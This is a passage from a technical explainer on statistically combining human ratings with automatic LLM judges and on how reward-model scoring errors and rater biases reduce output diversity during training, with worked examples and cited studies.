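Human ratings are necessary even when a metric correlates perfectly with them. A correlation of 1 shows only that the two sets of scores rise and fall together. The evaluator still needs human ratings to find out which human score corresponds to a metric score of 0, and raters disagree as much on these ratings as on any others.

With the metrics of 2018, the method in practice reduced the number of ratings needed by 7% to 13%, depending on the task and system. For one summariser, the same metric made each rating as informative as 1.06 ratings without it when people rated overall quality, and 1.15 when they edited the summaries. The method also needs metric scores for many more outputs than people rate. If the metric has scored only the rated outputs, the evaluator can't tell whether that sample is unusual, so the method doesn't help.

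### Prediction-powered inference

Automatic judges usually follow human opinion better than word overlap does. Researchers now often combine them with human labels through prediction-powered inference, which a team led by Angelopoulos introduced in 2023. The basic version adds two averages:

estimate = average judge score on the outputs without human labels + average of (human score − judge score) on the outputs with them.

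Suppose an automated judge approves 80% of 900 headlines that nobody has checked. People check another 100, chosen at random, and approve 71 of them, while the judge approves 82 of the same 100. The judge's approval rate is therefore about 11 percentage points too high, so we estimate that people would approve 80 − 11 = 69% of the 900.

A poor judge can make this estimate noisier than one based on the human labels alone. A later version, PPI++, therefore gives the judge's scores a weight, which falls towards zero if they are uninformative. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) point out in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, for an average score, this is equivalent to the control variates method from 2018.

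Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, applied the idea to win rates, where people read two models' answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Their judges ranged from small reward models to GPT-4. The best ready-made judge saved up to 12.2% of the human labels, and additional training on people's past choices raised the best saving to 24.8%. They give the saving as r², where r is the judge's correlation with single human choices. Those choices already include rater noise, so the two formulas agree.

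Even judges that often agree with people reduce the number of human ratings needed only slightly. Dorner and colleagues show that agreement is a poor guide to how much a judge helps. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are good, and a judge approves 95% of all the answers at random. It agrees with people 86% of the time, but its verdicts are uncorrelated with theirs, so it doesn't reduce the number of ratings needed at all. A judge that agrees with people 85% of the time can also overestimate or underestimate a model's average by as much as 15 percentage points, and leading models often differ by much less than that.

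They also prove a limit for yes-or-no scores. If the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers, r² can't exceed 0.5, so using the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed. In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' replies, the reduction stayed below a factor of two except when the strongest models judged a much weaker one. Today's judges are far better, but so are the models people most want to evaluate, so the limit can still apply. The proof assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. Where judging is much easier, a judge could save more human labels.

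### Two ways to correct a judge

Another method starts from the judge's error rates. Let q₁ be the share of good outputs that the judge approves, q₀ the share of bad outputs that it rejects, and p the share of all outputs that it approves. The true share of good outputs is then

(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend this formula, which comes from medical testing, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, a judge overrates any model whose true share of good outputs is below 75% and underrates any model above it. If half the outputs are good, the judge approves 60% of them all, and the formula recovers the true share: (0.6 − 0.3)/0.6 = 50%.

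Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference is the more precise of the two approaches. Their formulas give the following standard errors for the same judge, with half the outputs good, 200 human labels and unlimited judge verdicts.

| Method | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.5 |
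| Correction from error rates | 4.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference, basic | 3.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference, weighted | 2.8 |

Here the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge than to use its error rates to correct it. But all the other methods in the table need human labels from a random sample of the outputs under test. Lee and colleagues defend the error-rate formula for cases where the labelled outputs come from elsewhere, such as last month's model, and have a different share of good answers. The formula remains correct as long as the judge's error rates haven't changed. This assumption is risky, because Dorner and colleagues found that a judge's bias can depend strongly on which model it is judging. Lee and colleagues also treat the human verdict as the truth and leave disagreement between people for later work.

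### High agreement doesn't make correction unnecessary

Researchers often check a judge on a small human sample, report good agreement and then run their statistical tests on the judge's raw scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated this practice with two equally good systems. For ratings on a scale, false findings of a difference were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. A likely reason is that a judge with little random error gives very consistent scores, so even a small bias in favour of one system easily produces a statistically significant difference.

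He also gives an example with 860 real essays by students learning English, on four topics. Trained human raters gave the topics nearly equal average scores, with no significant difference (p = 0.47). Six language models scored the same essays, and on a random sample their average score agreed with human raters at a level of 0.66, which is usually described as substantial. But the models' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), mainly because the models overrated essays about being busy.

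To plan a study, Arawjo recommends estimating the effective sample size, the number of human labels that would be equally informative without a judge:

effective sample = n / (1 − r²(1 − n/N)),

where n is the number of human labels and N the total number of outputs. With 50 labels, 1,000 outputs and an r² of 0.4, the result is 81. His simulations suggest that a judge is worth using from an r² of about 0.4, which makes each label worth roughly one and a half, and that below 0.2 it isn't worth the trouble. He advises at least 30 human labels for each system. They must not be the labels that the developer used to improve the judge's prompt, or the judge will seem more accurate than it is.

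Choosing outputs at random for people to label matters more than the quality of the judge. If people label only the outputs that look suspicious, the measured bias applies only to those outputs. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) gives a method for checking the result repeatedly as labels arrive. Its error guarantee depends only on the random human checks, so it held in simulations even when all the judges failed together on about 8% of the items. With worse judges, people had to label more items.

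### A corrected average leaves the items uncorrected

In the headline example, the evaluator learns that the judge's approval rate is about 11 percentage points too high, but not which headlines it wrongly approved. The corrected average would be 69% whether the judge wrongly approved 15% of the headlines and wrongly rejected 4%, or wrongly approved 11% and wrongly rejected none. The verdicts on the 900 unchecked headlines don't change, so a developer who uses them to filter headlines would make the same mistakes as before.

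The quantity y − αm also can't serve as a better score for one output. For the summaries, with a correlation of 0.31, α is about 0.16. If two summaries are both rated 3 and their metric scores are 2 and −2, the formula gives 2.67 and 3.33. The summary with the higher metric score gets the lower number because the subtraction is meant to correct for a lucky sample, not to judge the text.

A sensible estimate for one summary would instead move towards the metric's prediction, but a weak metric helps only a little. Without the metric, the best simple estimate for a summary with one rating is halfway between that rating and the average of all summaries, with a typical error of 0.374 points. Adding the metric lowers the error to 0.365, while nine ratings without the metric would lower it to 0.17.

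## When can an automatic judge be trusted on a single output?

A developer who uses an automatic judge to filter headlines needs each verdict to be right, or at least a warning when one may be wrong.

To check an automatic judge's verdicts on single outputs, researchers need many human ratings of each output. In their study of repetitive chatbot answers, Jiang and colleagues used 50 open-ended requests. For each request, they collected 25 ratings, from 1 to 5, of each of 15 responses (18,750 ratings in all) and 25 preferences for each of ten pairs of responses (12,500 in all). They then tested how well three types of automatic score followed the human ones: perplexity under 56 language models, the outputs of six reward models, and the ratings of judges such as GPT-4o.

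None of the automatic scores matched people's preferences very well. Across all the pairs, GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of at most 0.24 with those preferences, while scores based on perplexity reached 0.31 to 0.46. The correlations were lower still among responses of similar quality and among those that divided the raters. The researchers suggest this may be because developers train models mostly on answers that clearly differ in quality.

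### A narrower range lowers the correlation

The correlation between a judge's scores and true quality depends on how much the texts vary in quality as well as on how accurate the judge is. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. If true quality has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 1/√(1 + 0.25) = 0.89. If true quality has a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.5/√(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.71, although the judge's errors are the same size. Statisticians call this effect range restriction.

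The main analysis by Jiang and colleagues doesn't correct for range restriction. They repeat the comparison with other ways of choosing the subsets and test whether the drops are statistically significant, but a drop caused by range restriction would pass both checks.

A rough correction is possible for the pairs. One subset contained the 60% of pairs that people found most similar. If preferences follow a bell curve and these are the 60% closest to zero, their standard deviation is u = 0.463 times the original one. Range restriction alone would then reduce a correlation r to

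ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²).

| Score | All 500 pairs | Expected in the similar 60% | Observed in the similar 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity under Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Tulu 3 8B reward model | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, rating overall quality | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

None of these three correlations fell further than expected from the narrower range. The correlations for some of the weaker reward models did, but with only 300 pairs the extra drop could easily be due to chance.

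The study's measure of disagreement has the same problem built in. For a pair of responses it is

1 − (votes for the more popular response + half the ties) / all votes.

This equals ½ − |d|/2, where d is the difference between the shares of people who prefer each response. The pairs with the most "disagreement" are therefore the pairs with the closest votes. A pair that all 25 people call a tie gets the highest possible value, although nobody disagreed. Among the 65% of pairs with the closest votes, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.03. Range restriction predicts about 0.12, but the gap is less than two standard errors.

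For ratings of single responses, the researchers measured disagreement by how evenly the 25 ratings were spread across the scale. Range restriction probably matters here too, because a response can average close to 1 or 5 only if nearly everyone agrees. The human average is also less precise when people disagree. If half the raters give 1 and half give 5, the average of 25 ratings has a standard error of 0.4.

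The experiment therefore doesn't show that judges make larger errors when two outputs are close in quality. Its practical warning still holds, because a developer choosing between two similarly good headlines will learn little from a judge whose errors are larger than the difference in quality between them.

### When two ratings of the same text are both right

Averaging 25 ratings treats each text as having one correct score. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) considers cases where a text has several. A person asked whether a comment is toxic may think that "yes" and "no" are both reasonable, because the tone is ambiguous or the instructions don't define toxicity. This is rating indeterminacy, which is distinct from differences in taste between raters because a single rater can accept both answers.

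A forced-choice form makes a rater pick one answer, while a response-set form lets them mark every answer they find reasonable. Forced choice can make a good judge look bad. Suppose people are asked whether a headline is misleading, and 40% find it clearly not misleading while 60% would accept either answer. A judge model's response sets follow the same pattern over many runs. On a forced-choice form, the people who accept both answers might all choose "no", while the model chooses "yes" whenever it accepts both. The majority label would then be "no" for the people and "yes" for the judge, even though their response sets match.

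Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the response sets from forced choices unless the form has an option for every combination of answers, such as "maybe" for someone who would accept both "yes" and "no". In their simulations, one rating per item on a form with all these options was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item on a form that lacked some.

They then tested five commercial models on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The rating form allowed only one answer, so the researchers had to assume how many of the people who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". The table shows how often a judge's decision to block or allow a comment would match the human decision under different assumptions. The usual method, which picks the judge that agrees most often with the majority label, always chose Claude Sonnet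 3.5.

| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 40% | 0.42 | 1.00 |

At 30%, the judge chosen by the usual method does 34% worse than the best available judge, which is the loss reported in the first version of the paper. But the figures for Mistral Small are what we would expect from a judge that flags every comment as toxic when more and more of the human labels become toxic under the assumption. The result shows that the usual method can choose badly, but how badly it does in practice depends on a share that nobody measured. Researchers would have to collect response sets to measure it.

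### Comparing a judge with one more person

When people disagree about a text, an evaluator can still check whether an automatic judge agrees with the group as well as another person would. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows that common ways of making this comparison favour the judge. The paper reanalyses ratings of 1,163 summaries of computer code, 400 commit messages (notes that explain a change to a program) and 124 code samples rated for readability. Each item had three, six or nine human ratings. The paper measures agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

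One criterion was how well a commit message explained the reason for a change. On the half of the messages where raters differed by at least two points, GPT-4's agreement with the median human rating was 0.63, while the raters' agreement with each other was 0.40. Part of this gap arises because GPT-4 was compared with a median of six ratings, which is less noisy than a single rating. When He and colleagues compared each rater with the median of the other five, agreement was 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead wasn't statistically significant.

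Selecting only disputed items also makes a judge look better than it is. On code summaries whose three raters all gave different scores for content, GPT-4-turbo beat the human baseline by 0.43. The researchers then put one of the human raters in the judge's place and selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed. This rater also beat the human baseline, by 0.48 for summaries of Java code and 0.39 for Python. On the same summaries, GPT-4-turbo's lead was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30. The selection guarantees that the two remaining raters agree poorly with each other, but it doesn't limit a third scorer's agreement with them in the same way, whether that scorer is human or machine.

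Over all items, the best judge from each original study scored below the matched human baseline on every criterion, though the difference for readability could be due to chance. The gap was small for explaining the reason for a change (0.75 for the judge against 0.78 for the human baseline) and large for the content of Java summaries (0.58 against 0.84). Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than these older judges, at least with the original prompts.

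Agreement among human raters doesn't make a judge's verdict reliable either. On summaries to which all three raters gave the same content score, the newer models' agreement with that score was only 0.52 to 0.68. But some of the lowest figures are misleading. Claude Opus 4.8's agreement was −0.03 on commit messages that all six raters scored identically for explaining the reason for the change. He and colleagues attribute this to the lopsided spread of scores on those messages, a problem much like range restriction.

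### Good rankings from poor verdicts

Like a noisy metric, a judge with unreliable verdicts can still rank systems well. *JuStRank* (Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared the rankings from 48 judge setups with a leaderboard based on human votes, and found that how well a judge does on single verdicts doesn't always match how well it ranks systems. Many researchers take this to mean that a judge's rankings can be trusted even when its single verdicts are unreliable.

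Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested that belief after registering their hypotheses. Five models judged 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena that users had voted on. Each judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if its two verdicts conflicted. Cohen's κ measures agreement with the individual votes (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and Kendall's τ measures agreement with the human ranking of nine systems. For the 23 pairs of systems with a clear winner in the human votes, the last column shows how many clear winners each judge found and how many of those were right.

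| Judge | Verdicts (κ) | Ranking (τ) | System pairs in the wrong order, of 36 | Right winners / winners found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 / 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 / 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 17 / 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 15 / 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | 7 / 14 |

Verdicts were poor for every judge, but the rankings ranged from very good to nearly useless. Han and Kim had predicted a median τ above 0.8, and it was 0.67. (They dropped a sixth judge after seeing the results of three others, for what they describe as logistical reasons.)

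The low values of κ make the verdicts look worse than they are. Each verdict is compared with a single user's vote, and that user may have an unusual preference. The researchers also left out tied votes but allowed the judges to call ties, so every tie a judge called counted against it. Han and Kim cite an analysis by the Arena team in which voters agreed with twelve unanimous judges only 60.6% of the time. With one vote per comparison, nobody can tell how many of those disagreements are the judges' mistakes.

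Collecting more verdicts reduces noise but doesn't correct bias. With 25 verdicts, Haiku and Flash-Lite each reliably found the human favourite in 22 of the 23 pairs of systems, whereas 25 human votes did so in only 15. These two judges often disagree with individual voters, but their verdicts are less noisy than the votes. GPT-6 Luna, which strongly favoured Anthropic's systems, failed on 16 of the 23 pairs even with the largest samples tested, up to 100 verdicts.

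Developers without human votes often check a result by repeating the comparison with another company's model. Haiku and Luna picked the same winner in eight of 23 comparisons and were right in seven of them, but the other 15 were left without a result. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 and were both wrong on the same one, so the second judge added nothing. Someone who sees only that two judges agree can't tell which of these situations applies.

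### Asking the same judge again

The simplest way to test a single verdict is to run the judge again on the same output. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had twelve models rate responses to 5,000 prompts. Each model rated each response ten times, with some randomness in the sampling. Even for the most stable models, only 70% to 80% of ratings matched the model's most frequent rating of the same response, and for the least stable models, 40% to 50% did.

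The ratings also bunched near the top of the scale, which produced many ties. Each prompt had two responses, one of which GPT-4 had preferred. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B rated the preferred response higher in 50% of pairs and rated the two responses equally in 42%. A ten-point scale reduced the ties to 27% but raised the share of pairs in the wrong order from 7% to 12%.

A judge's token probabilities contain more information than the rating it prints. If p(k) is the probability that the judge would print the score k, the weighted score is

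Σ k · p(k).

For example, a judge may give each of two headlines a 70% chance of a 4, with the other 30% on 5 for one headline and on 3 for the other. Both would most likely be rated 4, but their probability-weighted scores are 4.3 and 3.7. Weighted scores don't change between runs and rarely tie. In tests of whether a judge scores the better of two responses higher, they were as accurate as ordinary ten-point ratings or more accurate, by up to five percentage points on average.

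A stable verdict can still be wrong. Han and Kim ran some comparisons three times, and GPT-6 Luna gave the same verdict each time in 81% of them, although it hardly agreed with voters.

### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction uses a judge's past errors to turn each new score into a set of plausible human scores. It requires n outputs that have both a human score, y, and a judge's score, ŷ. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tried the method with four models on 240 summaries that people had rated from 1 to 5.

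1. Find the size of the judge's error, |ŷ − y|, for each of these outputs.
2. Choose the share of misses to allow, α. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. This is the threshold, q.
3. For a new output with the score ŷ, report every score on the scale that is no more than q away from ŷ.

With 99 rated outputs and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest error. If q is 1, a judge's score of 3 gives the set {2, 3, 4}. Sets built this way will contain the human score at least 90% of the time, provided the new outputs are like the rated ones. This guarantee is an average over outputs, so the sets could contain the human score for every output in an easy 80% but for only half of the hard 20%.

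At this level, the sets contained about 3.0 scores on average for relevance, 3.9 for coherence, and 4.9 for both fluency and consistency with the article. A set of all five possible scores always includes the right one but gives the developer no information about the output.

Gupta and Kumar recommend accepting a verdict when the set is small and asking a person when it is large. The formula gives reason to doubt this advice, because it uses the same threshold for every output. Once the judge, criterion and calibration sample are fixed, the size of the set therefore depends only on the judge's score.

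| Judge's score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the set if q = 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Size of the set if q = 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Size of the set if q = 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Two summaries that both score 4 get sets of the same size, even if one is much harder to judge. This also weakens the paper's two main arguments that size measures difficulty. The first is that different judges tended to produce large sets for the same summaries, but similar scores alone would cause this. The second is that size had a correlation of 0.58 with the judges' actual errors, but that figure pools four criteria with very different thresholds. Within single criteria, the correlation was 0.34 for consistency, 0.16 for coherence, 0.15 for fluency and about zero for relevance.

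Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, avoid the fixed threshold. They use the raw values behind the judge's probabilities for each possible score, and learn from rated examples how these relate to human scores. Two outputs with the same printed score can then get intervals of different widths. With GPT-4o mini as the judge and summaries from the same collection, one of their methods produced these average widths, on a scale that runs from 1 to 5 and so has a width of 4:

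| Criterion | Average width |
|---|---|
| Consistency | 1.15 |
| Fluency | 1.44 |
| Relevance | 2.09 |
| Coherence | 2.87 |

Fluency and consistency, which Gupta and Kumar consider too unreliable to leave to a judge, have the narrowest intervals here. Bias in the judge's scores could explain the difference between the two findings. If people give almost every summary a 5 for fluency and the judge gives almost every summary a 3, a set centred on the judge's score has to cover the whole scale to include the human score. A method that learns how the two scores are related can form a narrow interval around 5 instead. But a narrow interval isn't evidence that the judge is good, because a program that ignored the summaries and always predicted 5 would do just as well.

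These intervals also need enough human ratings. On four reasoning datasets with only about 100 rated examples each for calibration, the same method produced intervals 3.0 to 3.8 wide, nearly the whole scale.

### Preference cycles

Gupta and Kumar also looked for contradictions in each judge's preferences. They had the judge compare eight summaries of each article, two at a time, and counted cycles, in which it preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Depending on the judge and the criterion, 33% to 67% of articles had at least one cycle, although fewer than 5% of groups of three summaries formed one.

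The two figures are more consistent than they seem, because eight summaries make 56 groups of three. Llama 3.1 70B's 0.8% rate for coherence therefore amounts to an average of 0.45 cycles per article. If cycles were distributed randomly across articles, about 36% of articles would have at least one, close to the 33% observed. A judge that chose at random in every comparison would produce an average of 14 cycles per article.

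A cycle means that the three verdicts can't all follow from one ranking, but it doesn't show which one is wrong, and the summaries may just be about equally good. Reversing as few verdicts as possible to remove the cycles didn't consistently bring the rankings of systems closer to the human ones.

### A risk score for a panel of judges

Some developers have several models vote on each item and accept the majority verdict. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, propose a score for how risky each of these verdicts is. SCUR (Structured Cross-fitted Uncertainty Risk) requires no human labels. It starts from each judge's probability that answer A is better than answer B, and fits a statistical model that separates the panel's shared preference from each judge's own leanings. Three warning signs follow:

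- Uncertainty (u) is high when the panel's predicted preference is close to an even split.
- Mismatch (c) is high when individual judges are unsure, or when their probabilities differ from what the other judges' responses would predict.
- Sensitivity (s) is high when the preference changes after someone swaps the order of the answers or rewords the instructions.

The method converts each sign to a percentile among unlabelled items and combines them:

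risk = 1 − [(1 − u)(1 − c)(1 − s)]^(1/3).

Percentiles of 0.84, 0.78 and 0.75 give a risk of 0.79. A single very high percentile can raise the risk. In one Chatbot Arena comparison, all the judges voted for one answer and the human voter chose the other. The judges were unanimous, but the risk was 0.97 because the preference depended heavily on the order of the answers.

The table shows the share of majority verdicts that were wrong. The simpler score uses only the panel's average probability, and the last column is calculated from the first two.

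| Test | Judges | All items | Safest half by SCUR | Safest half by simpler score | Other half by SCUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (preferences) | 17 | 34.3% | 19.5% | 22.9% | 49% |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 5 | 37.1% | 23.8% | 29.0% | 50% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam) | 17 | 23.0% | 6.2% | 7.9% | 40% |
| HaluEval (invented facts) | 6 | 19.4% | 7.9% | 8.1% | 31% |

On the half of Chatbot Arena items that SCUR marked as riskier, the 17 judges' majority verdict was no better than chance, so a developer could send those items to people. But most of the improvement in the safer half comes from the panel's average probability, which is much easier to calculate.

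On Chatbot Arena, one in five verdicts in the safer half is still wrong, though some of these apparent errors may come from unusual votes rather than bad verdicts. The method did much better on MMLU, where each question has one correct answer, than on preferences between open-ended answers.

SCUR also ranks verdicts without estimating how many are wrong. A developer with new data would need human labels to learn whether 6% or 20% of the verdicts in the safest half are wrong. Ba and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't guarantee a correct verdict if the judges share a bias. If every judge prefers the same flawed answer, in either order and under any instructions, all three warning signs stay low.

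### Rubrics written for each prompt

Instead of flagging doubtful verdicts, an evaluator can give the judge easier questions. A rubric for a single prompt lists what a good answer to that prompt should contain or avoid, and the judge checks each point separately. A rubric for the story about Agassi might have four points:

- The headline names Agassi.
- It makes clear that he has withdrawn.
- It names the Australian Open.
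- It contains nothing that the article contradicts.

"Agassi withdraws from Australian Open" passes on every point, while "Agassi withdraws from French Open" fails the last two. The rubric therefore catches the false headline that ROUGE-L rewarded, and a developer can see from the failed points what is wrong with it. A person can also check each answer against the article much more easily than an overall rating of 4.

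Narrow questions leave less room for rating indeterminacy but don't remove it. "Bows out" could mean that Agassi lost a match, so two careful raters might disagree on whether the headline makes his withdrawal clear. If a judge is right on each of the four points 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will also wrongly fail a perfect headline on at least one point 19% of the time. A judge can still favour its own work when the criteria are specific, as Pombal and colleagues found with programs.

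A rubric covers only what its writer thought of. If the writer had added "mentions the injury", the editor's headline would have failed. A clumsy headline that includes all the facts gets full marks, and an especially witty one can't score higher. For a short story, a rubric can check that the text is under 500 words, includes a dragon and ends at sea, but these points may have little to do with whether anyone enjoys reading it. The writer could add "the ending is moving", but then the judge would again be giving an opinion on which good readers differ.

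Many different answers can pass the same rubric, so rubrics suit open-ended tasks better than similarity to one reference does. But the uneven model would still get full marks.

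## What happens when scores for single outputs are used to train a model?

A judge's slight preference for one of two equally good headlines has little effect on an average rating. But if developers train a model on that judge's scores, the model may almost stop producing the other headline.

Reinforcement learning usually needs a numerical score for each output, which comes from a reward model or an automatic checker. Training adjusts the network so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, samples several outputs for one prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each output's score. It then makes outputs with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely. Suppose the uneven model writes six copies of headline A and two of B, and all eight score 5. Every difference from the average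 is zero, so GRPO leaves the model as uneven as before.

### The penalised objective

Average reward alone can't prevent narrowing, as the four headlines showed, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

average reward − b · KL(p‖p₀).

Here p₀ is the starting model's distribution, p is the trained model's, and b is the weight of the penalty. The solution is the formula from which Tan and colleagues derived their trade-off between likelihood and reward, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof of it. Giving slightly more probability to output y changes the objective at the rate

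r(y) − b · (log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + 1),

where r(y) is the reward. At the best distribution this rate is the same for every output, because otherwise moving some probability from one output to another would help. So log(p(y)/p₀(y)) equals r(y)/b plus a constant, which means that

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/b).

Training multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(r/b), then rescales the results so they add up to 1. If all four headlines earn the same reward, the uneven model's probabilities stay at 0.70, 0.28, 0.01 and 0.01. The penalty preserves the starting model's variety but doesn't add to it.

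The formula also assumes that the network can represent any distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested very simple models, which choose each token based only on the previous one, with a reward for valid outputs and a b of 0.02. Across eight starting models, 99.6% of the trained models' outputs were valid, but their variety almost disappeared. Their average total variation distance from the target distribution was 0.70, although models of the same type could get within 0.36. A simple model that covered the target well produced valid outputs only 43% of the time, so these models apparently could not avoid errors without losing variety. Large networks are far more flexible, and the experiment doesn't show how strongly this effect applies to them.

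### Small scoring errors become large differences

The ratio between two outputs' probabilities changes by a factor of exp(d/b), where d is the difference between their rewards. If two equally good answers start with equal probabilities and the reward model wrongly scores one 0.2 higher, that answer becomes exp(0.2/b) times as probable as the other.

| Penalty weight b | Odds after training | Share of the favoured answer |
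|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 55 to 1 | 98% |

An error of 0.2 would be hard to notice on a five-point scale. If the four headlines started equal and only A's score was 0.2 too high, A would end up with 95% of the probability at b = 0.05, and the others with 1.7% each. A larger b would reduce this effect, but *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that it would also keep the model close to a starting point that people like less.

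Averaging over many outputs removes random errors from an evaluation, but not from training. A reward model usually gives the same text the same score every time, so a random error favours the same headline throughout training. If 1,000 equally good headlines had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, training at b = 0.05 would leave less variety than 200 equally likely headlines. Reward models are also least informative when answers are close in quality, as the tests of automatic judges showed.

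GRPO can amplify errors in a second way, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. The standard version divides each score's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If eight headlines are equally good and their scores differ by about 0.01 through error alone, the division turns those differences into values of about 1. The model then gets as strong a push as it would from a group with real differences of several points. In their experiments, a Llama model trained with GRPO won 52.6% of its comparisons on a standard test without the division and 48.7% with it, and its answers were slightly more varied without it. Removing the division made no real difference in mathematics, where a checker marks answers right or wrong without noise.

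### Typicality bias

Some scoring errors come from the raters. If people slightly favour familiar text, a reward model that learns their preferences perfectly will learn this too. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the tendency typicality bias and write the reward as

r(y) = true quality + a · log p₀(y),

where a is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the solution gives

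p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + a/b) · exp(true quality/b).

Among equally good answers, training therefore raises each starting probability to the power 1 + a/b. If a/b is 4, a 60/40 split becomes 88/12, because 0.6⁵ is about 7.6 times 0.4⁵. If a/b is 1, the uneven model ends up with the same probabilities it had at temperature 0.5, with A at 86%. Collecting more ratings with the same bias wouldn't prevent this.

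To estimate a, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the response with the higher likelihood under a base model also got the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of a was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below the average difference in likelihood to one above it raised a response's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 17 to 19 percentage points. In four other preference datasets, the preferred response had the higher likelihood 54% to 62% of the time, but those comparisons didn't control for correctness, and GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of them.

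This is good evidence that raters favour predictable text, but weaker evidence about how much this preference narrows the model's outputs. Equally correct responses can differ in clarity, for example, and a clearer response may be both more helpful and more predictable. The estimates also use the average log-likelihood per token, while the formula needs the log-likelihood of the whole text. For responses of 100 tokens, an a of 0.57 for the per-token average is equivalent to 0.0057 for the whole text. With b = 0.1, the power would then be 1.06 instead of 6.7, and a 60/40 split would become about 61/39.

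### Narrowing before any preference training

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured when in training a model's answers become less varied. They used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published a version after each stage of training. They drew 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings. Olmo 3's Think models learned to reason before answering, and its Instruct models answer directly. The table shows how much of the base model's variety each stage removed or restored.

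| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | −62% | −38% |
| Learning from ranked pairs | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Variety left at the end | 38% | 34% |

Most of the loss came before the models saw any preference data, so typicality bias in that data can't be the main cause. The Think examples came from only two other models, which probably explains much of the drop. Instruct's first stage started from the already narrowed Think model, so its 38% includes some recovery. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of its variety. Reinforcement learning can still be harmful on particular tasks. On school mathematics problems, it reduced the Instruct model's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's.

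However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that imitation could also bring a model with too little variety closer to the target, so it doesn't always narrow a model.

The outputs lost variety mainly in meaning rather than wording. On story prompts, the Think model's score for varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who counted only distinct phrases would have concluded that training had made the stories more varied.

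### Asking for several answers with probabilities

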